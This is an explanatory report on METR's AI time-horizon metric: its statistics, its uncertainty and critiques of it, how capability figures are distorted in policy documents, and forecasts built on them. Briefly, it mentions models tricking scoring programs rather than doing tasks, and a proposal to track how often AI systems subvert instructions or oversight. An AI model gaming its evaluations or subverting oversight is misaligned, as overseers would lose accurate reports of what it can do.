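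The model then attempts each task several times without human help. Kwa and colleagues used about eight attempts per task, and METR later used six. Each attempt either passes or fails. On tasks with a continuous score, such as a program's speed, the pass mark represents human performance. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also look for passes in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

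Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon at any other success rate P is

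h × (1/P − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on LessWrong. The ratio of 25 minutes to 137 minutes is 0.18, which makes β about 0.81. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It also gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. One of the original study's lead authors estimated in a later note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than one faulty task in a hundred.

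Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. In the original study, horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

### How precise the figures are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The lead author said the error bars should be taken literally, writing "I really have no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

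The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, but strong models pass most of METR's tasks. The enlarged set that METR adopted in early 2026 contains 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of them and used an expert's figure instead. According to the lead author's note, these include most of the longer tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

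With so few long tasks, small statistical choices matter more. Until 3 March 2026, METR's procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves. The penalty flattened every curve slightly, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a research note that METR published later that month. In the same note, METR tested other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

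| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| The same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The shared-slope method in the second row predicted results on unseen task families better than any other method in the note, including METR's own. Most of the alternatives still gave estimates inside METR's published interval, which was already very wide.

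There is only weak evidence that contamination caused the fall on private tasks, although the questions and solutions for about 15% of the tasks are public. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10% when the public tasks were removed. Nearly all of the change for Opus 4.6 came from a handful of research-engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and Opus 4.6 also does well on this kind of optimisation problem elsewhere. A more likely explanation for the fall is that a few tasks can change a horizon by hours.

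Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct for. In its note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave the 36% reduction in the table's third row. But adding noise sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so the adjustment is very uncertain.

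METR's treatment of failed human attempts probably biases horizons the other way, making them too short. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Some of those who failed would presumably have needed more time than those who succeeded, which would make the tasks longer than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took the failures into account and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. METR's lead author agrees about the direction of the effect but says people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

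A model that makes fewer mistakes can get a shorter 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

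### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

The doubling time is much less sensitive to these problems. If every task were twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. Even an error that affects only one end of the trend has a limited effect. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. If o3's true horizon were half the published figure, it would still have doubled 10.7 times in that period. ErnestScribbler found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

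An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. METR seldom has human times for long tasks, so it may have overestimated or underestimated their length. It may also have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this second possibility without more data from METR.

The lead author still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and the forecast based on it, more firmly than the time horizon of any single model. The author also defends the broader idea that the time people take to complete tasks can be used to turn a benchmark score into an intuitive measure of capability.

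### Objections and replies

In *How to game the METR plot*, a critic on LessWrong pointed out that the leading models' progress in 2025 was in the one-to-four-hour range, which had only 14 tasks in the original set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all the two-to-four-hour tasks. There were about six of these, mostly cybersecurity exercises. METR largely accepts this objection and, in its March 2026 note, names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty.

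The critic also observed that METR has published descriptions of the tasks' topics, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to raise its horizon. Removing the public tasks checks for leaked answers but not for practice on similar problems. METR's lead author concedes that developers can use any automatically scored task for training, so it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating how well models do at real work.

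Another suspicion was that METR's choice of curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that many other curves give the same trend. The reply is convincing because METR fits each model's curve without using the model's release date, so the calculation doesn't force later models onto an exponential trend.

The critic's stronger argument was that a horizon adds little to an ordinary score. Using only each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, the critic recovered much the same trend. METR used a similar shortcut for *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found that on its own tasks the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method. The horizon therefore contains roughly the same information about a model as its score does, but it is easier to interpret because a reader who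 has never seen the test can understand "two hours".

#### Realism and context

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and don't require cooperation with anyone. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. These results support the trend of growing time horizons more than the specific horizon lengths.

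The people in the comparison also lack context. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

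Commercial data may show a wider gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for research work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from models' scores on another index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. METR did not measure the inferred horizons, so part of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons.

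#### Other kinds of work

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 72 seconds to three minutes on such tasks. The lead author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

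Task length may be the wrong scale for some work, because a time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the model. Nguyen and Fithian find a strong relationship between length and difficulty in METR's software tasks, but they cite other studies that found a weak one for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that models did no worse on the better-paid jobs, which presumably take longer, and METR's lead author did not know why.

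### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can also run for days on work that METR would count as short. By METR's definition, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

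A related mistake is to treat the horizon as a maximum. The model o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours and failed some that take much less than two. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as the duration of "the longest task that the model can complete", though it then explains the method correctly.

#### "It can do any task of that length"

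Even within software, a model fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. For 80% reliability, tasks have to be four to six times shorter, and some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the task's length and chance. Someone who has seen a model do a particular job well can therefore be more confident about that job than the horizon alone would justify. Running a model again on a job it has failed will often waste money.

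Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a study in which requiring a model to succeed four times in a row made the 50% horizon about 2.3 times shorter. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the horizon would be nearly eight times shorter for a model with GPT-5's slope.

The curve also doesn't show at what point in a long task a model goes wrong. One popular interpretation compares a horizon to the half-life of a radioactive atom, with the same risk of failure in every minute of work. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that horizon curves can't show which view is right. If the risk is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others, the tasks that a model gets through will mostly be the low-risk ones, so the average risk will appear to fall with length.

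Both readings also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps and found that accuracy fell on the steps that the short and long versions had in common. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may be different in real software work, but the results are a good reason not to treat a long job as a chain of short ones.

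#### "AI gets twice as good every seven months"

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the time horizon, the length of task at which models succeed half the time. If GPT-5's horizon doubled and its slope stayed the same, its success rate would rise from 66% to 78% on one-hour tasks and from 26% to 39% on eight-hour tasks. That is a substantial improvement, but neither rate doubles. A company might also save much less than half of its remaining labour costs, because the failures that are left may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

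Doublings aren't all equal improvements either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Once rescaled, their estimates of the models' overall ability nearly matched METR's horizons, so the chart may be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

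Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no interval scale exists for AI capability. Saying how fast AI is improving requires at least such a scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. The time horizon is measured in hours, but nobody has shown that each additional hour reflects the same gain in ability.

### The November 2026 update

In an update METR published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four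 months, not seven, for METR's earlier chart. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they double every seven.

A rough check supports the faster pace for recent models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about 3.6 times in 11 months, or once every three months. Opus 4.6's horizon on private tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, gives about 2.9 doublings, or one every four months. Neither figure is exact, because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between, but both are hard to reconcile with a doubling time of seven months.

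The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. METR most lacked long tasks. However, Newsroom America says the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, and estimated times were a major source of error in the original set.

Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

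## How the figures travel into policy

Officials usually get capability figures second- or third-hand, from reports that specialists write for them. Each time a figure is repeated, the writer can drop the name of the test, the people the AI was compared with or the success rate. Three figures can be traced clearly through documents that cite one another: the virology result, a set of "PhD-level" comparisons by the UK government, and METR's time horizon. A fourth can be traced from Humanity's Last Exam to the US Congress.

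### The virology result

On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions matched to each expert's speciality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which the state's governor had requested, states that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists". The report gives a reference but does not name the test or the task, so a reader could take the sentence as a claim about virologists' work in general. Earlier, it warns that exams developed for people may be a poor guide to what models can do in use.

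Jassi Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that some models "now outperform expert virologists" on the test. Pannu named the test but did not give the percentage (*Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, 2025).

Two months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) named the task again when they cited the figure in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries. They write that a model outperformed 94% of domain experts "at troubleshooting virology lab protocols", and add that the effect on real risk remains very uncertain because weapons are hard to make and uplift studies are hard to run. They also use the figure as evidence that models can supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people usually learn by working in a lab. A question-and-answer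 test can capture only the part of that skill that experts can put into words or pictures.

The wording in the most widely endorsed document is therefore more precise than in the earlier versions. But repeating the claim adds no evidence, because every version depends on the same test. The documents also aren't independent, since the California report's two lead writers contributed to the international one.

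### "PhD-level" in a UK government report

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published its first overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report compares models with experts on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The Institute describes them as PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy.

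The report's summary says that models now exceed the expert baseline "by up to 60%", which is a relative figure. The experts scored 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points. A reader who added 60 points instead would get 98%. The summary also says that models are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which means a score of about 84% against 44%. The Institute gives the experts' scores later, beside its charts, so someone who reads only the summary can't work out the models' scores.

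A blog post by the AI Security Institute has a heading that says models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise "in chemistry and biology", but the text below it says that chemistry is "fast catching up". This could mean with the experts or with the models' results in biology. The law firm CMS took it the first way. Its summary is more careful than the Institute's heading, since it says that models outperform "PhD-level baselines" in biology and are catching up in chemistry, and it mentions that the evidence comes from question-answer tests.

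The UK government announced the report in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The release relabelled the experts "PhD-level researchers", although they could include policy professionals. It kept the phrase "on scientific knowledge tests" and stated that the results came from controlled tests, not real-world use. The Institute had described expert-level cybersecurity tasks as typically requiring over 10 years of experience. The release changed this to "up to 10 years", which makes the models' achievement look smaller.

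The UK government's press release described the pace of progress more accurately than the Institute's summary did. The summary says that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", but the measure that doubled was the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time. The press release said that the duration of some cyber tasks was doubling.

The press release's weakest claim is that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". As evidence, the Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But keener novices may have used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway, and the passage gives no success rate for novices without a model.

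It has better evidence on writing instructions for experiments. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's success rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high, and those who succeeded would still have to carry out the protocol.

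### Time horizons and exams

METR usually quotes a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Bengio and colleagues used the stricter 80% standard in their opening list of developments, writing that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour.

An 80% success rate means one failure in five, which is a loose standard for "reliably", and they later say it is probably too low for many professional uses. There they also give the 50% figure and point out that METR's tasks leave out much of the messiness of real software work. But in one passage they write that the "complexity" of the tasks doubles every seven months, when METR measured their length.

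*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI, says that AI can complete software tasks "requiring multiple hours of human programmer time", and gives no success rate. Models do complete some tasks of that length, but the summary omits the half-hour figure in the original report's opening list.

Reports of exam results vary in accuracy. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), written for California legislators about to vote on an AI safety bill, says that "GPT-4 passed the bar exam". Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine. Both keep the sound part of the original result, the pass, and omit the claim about the top 10% of test-takers, which depended on a weak comparison group. But the committee's next sentence says that chatbots "readily pass for" licensed professionals, which an exam pass doesn't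 show.

Pannu told Congress that Humanity's Last Exam shows reasoning models "do not yet outperform expert humans". Humanity's Last Exam reports no human score, so it can't show this, whether or not it was true at the time. Pannu also said that GPQA shows models exceeding experts in subjects including biology. The overall result is solid, but few of the questions in GPQA's Diamond subset are on biology.

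| Figure | Document | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Götting and colleagues, 2025 | o3 outscored 94% of experts | Original: matched questions on one test |
| | Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" | Lost the test and the task |
| | Pannu, December 2025 | "now outperform expert virologists" | Kept the test, lost the percentage |
| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 94% "at troubleshooting virology lab protocols" | Kept the task, added doubt about real risk |
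| PhD-level | AI Security Institute, chart notes | Experts score 38% and 48% | Original: "PhD holders or equivalent professionals" |
| | AI Security Institute, summary | "far surpassed PhD-level experts" | Kept "some domain-specific expertise", lost the scores |
| | UK government, press release | "outperforming PhD-level researchers" | Kept the kind of test, changed the people |
| | CMS | "outperform PhD-level baselines in biology" | Kept the kind of test, separated the subjects |
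| Time horizon | METR, 2025 | GPT-5: 25 minutes at 80%, 137 minutes at 50% | Original |
| | Bengio and colleagues, opening list | "reliably", about half an hour | Lost the success rate, which appears later |
| | BISI | "multiple hours" | Lost the success rate, lengthened the task |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Phan and colleagues, 2025 | No human score | Original |
| | Pannu, December 2025 | "do not yet outperform expert humans" | Added a comparison with people |

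### Where a figure has consequences

A capability figure matters most when a rule sets out what a developer must do once its model reaches a certain level. The leading AI companies have written such rules into their safety frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues quote Anthropic's early 2025 threshold for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. A model reached that threshold if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's high-risk threshold included meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Google's threshold for cyberattacks was met if a model could cut the attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more.

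These thresholds describe what people could do with a model. Uplift studies can measure that, but a model's own score on a virology test can't.

The companies adopted stricter safeguards without waiting for such studies. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that several of its biology evaluations showed its models "on the cusp" of the threshold. Later that year, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as a precaution, while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the capability. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold. (The California report mistakenly adds a "not", saying Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards "were not needed".) The companies based these decisions on their own evaluations, and none of the accounts gives the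 94% figure as the deciding factor.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, lets companies set their own capability thresholds. The bill is meant to implement the California report's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Neither condition depends on a benchmark. These developers must publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

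The definition of catastrophic risk does contain a headline phrase, "expert-level assistance". It covers a model that provides such assistance in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction, where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The committee's analysis lists no definition of "expert-level". A question-and-answer test is relevant evidence if the phrase means the advice an expert would give, but if it means help that lets a novice do what an expert can, only an uplift study comes close to measuring it. The bill also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, which suggests comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

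Benchmarks have a more direct role in the EU AI Act. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, expect them to help providers of high-risk systems show that they meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). They also expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk (Article 51 and Annex XIII). The first two drafts of the accompanying code of practice gave benchmarks as an example of the best evaluations for assessing these risks.

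A faulty answer key or a test that measures the wrong thing could therefore affect a company's legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow models' general capabilities. A regulator who relied on one of those benchmarks might conclude that a model had become safer when it had only become more capable.

### Are policymakers misled?

The charge applies more to summaries than to recommendations. The California report uses the 94% to show that capabilities have advanced since the governor vetoed an earlier bill. It recommends more disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. The case for these would be nearly as strong if o3 had outscored only 60% of the virologists, because the measures are meant largely to produce better evidence.

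One of Pannu's five recommendations to Congress is to fund the tracking of benefits and risks from language models and the agents and robots that work with them. The other four concern specialised biological models, biological data, laboratory safety and synthetic DNA. None of the five depends on how much models outperform virologists.

Even so, many officials will read only a summary or a press release, where the qualifiers tend to be missing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the Institute's findings "will be used to inform policy decisions", but doesn't tie any decision to a particular score. Such documents don't show what ministers later remembered. The documents traced here are few, and specialists wrote most of them, so a speech or a briefing note might distort the figures much more.

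Officials often can't wait for a better number. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. In biology the delay could be long, since researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons risk breaking national security laws or international treaties. Publishing the results could also help an attacker. So researchers test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well the results apply to weapons.

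An imperfect figure can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. Suppose that a safeguard costs C and would prevent an attack that does damage L and has probability p. The safeguard is worth its cost if

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

A safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage is worth adopting if the probability of that damage is above 1%. Officials who put the probability at 3% and at 10% should both adopt it, so an exaggerated test result that moves someone from 3% to 10% doesn't change the decision. If the safeguard costs $50 million, the threshold is 5%, and the same exaggeration would change it. Poor figures can therefore be adequate for deciding on cheap measures such as disclosure, but bans and licensing require better ones.

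Bommasani and colleagues make a similar case for thresholds, which they call "often imperfect but necessary". They advise governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as update its value. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest possible replacements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Benchmarks may not show how much AI research is done by AI, so the paper proposes that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital such as computing, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight. Companies already hold much of this information, but some of it is commercially sensitive, and Chan and colleagues accept that governments may have to collect it in confidence.

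### What errors in each direction cost

Overstated figures can lead legislators to regulate the wrong systems. Chatbots have a memorable comparison with virologists, but there is no similar figure for the specialised models that design proteins and viruses, and Pannu says that their risks get relatively little attention. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools. Of that 23%, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the best-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Headline figures may not be why these risks get less attention, but a legislator who knows only the 94% figure would probably start with chatbots.

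Overstatement can also lead people to rely on AI too early. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models pass medical exams, but cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A health service that saw only the exam results might let a chatbot advise patients without a doctor's review. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could also push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

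Understated figures lead to late preparation. They are especially dangerous under the rule the companies followed in 2025, which was to add safeguards unless testing could rule out the capability. Under that rule, a test that overstates a model's capability leads a company to add safeguards sooner than it needs to, but one that understates it may lead the company to rule out a real danger.

Weak testing methods are one reason figures understate what models can do. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around a model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have also drawn stronger cyber capabilities from some models than pre-release tests found.

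Official reports also take months to write and approve. The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues covered evidence published before December 2025 and gave the 50% time horizon of the best systems as just over two hours. That same month, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon several times as long. By March, Chan and colleagues were citing an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, more than double the half-hour in the February report. A government that planned around the February figures would have been preparing for models that were already out of date.

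## How the figures enter forecasts

Governments need forecasts to prepare for AI models that don't exist yet, and forecasters often start from a capability figure. They can extend its past trend, use it as an input to a larger forecasting model, or predict when an AI system will reach a particular score.

### Extending a trend

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A common next milestone is a working month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach it is

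log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6.

At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 9.5 months, until early September 2027. At the older pace of seven months, it takes about 18 months, until around the start of June 2028.

An error in the starting point has a limited effect. If the true horizon were 13.5 hours, reaching 167 would take one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months. The choice of success rate matters more. In METR's original study, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If that is still true, reaching a month-long horizon at 80% takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings, and the forecast lengthens from 9.5 months to 17–19 months.

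The calculation also assumes that the pace stays constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted later results, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On three of the measures, including METR's horizons, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. The line for reasoning models rose roughly two to three times as fast.

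Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. One of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date, which a straight line never does. Curves that fit the past about equally well can therefore give very different forecasts for the 2030s. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

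The tasks also have to stay comparable as they get longer. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original study's main authors pointed out that most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR's tasks at the time involved no back-and-forth with a person, so a very long horizon could mean either that a model can handle a long project with a manager's usual feedback or that it can do the whole job alone.

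### A score as an input to a model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" the milestone would require. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency.

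They also say the method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling will be easier than the last. The model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", but there is little data to set it. According to the January note for METR, changing this one parameter can move the date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

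A simplified version in calendar time shows why. Suppose the horizon starts at 27 hours and the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time to 167 hours | Time for ten doublings (about 14 working years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 8.7 months | 23 months |
| The same time | 9.5 months | 36 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 10.3 months | 57 months |

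The dates for reaching a month-long horizon differ by less than two months, too little to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's. After ten doublings, the dates differ by almost three years. In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternative inputs, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. For uplift, they estimate how fast (uplift − 1) doubles and extend that trend. They subtract 1 so that no speed-up counts as zero. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next three doublings bring uplift to 2, 3 and 5. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the model is meant to predict, but staff may overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

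AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model.

### A score that settles a question

Forecasting websites need questions with clear answers, and test scores can supply them. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A single system must meet four criteria, two of which are benchmark scores. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one try at each. It must also pass a two-hour Turing test and be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

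Forecasters are predicting the date when a system meets the last of the four criteria. If each criterion had an independent 80% chance of being met by a given year, the chance of all four being met would be 41%, though progress on one probably goes with progress on the others. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one MMLU subject were wrong, a system that always gave the true answer would fail the MMLU criterion. Developers also tend to stop reporting scores on saturated tests, so a system might be able to meet the criteria before anyone checks. A headline that reports the median forecast as "AGI by" a certain year leaves out these complications.

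### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, one new figure changed several published forecasts within a week. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

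On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts many benchmarks on one scale.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
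| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

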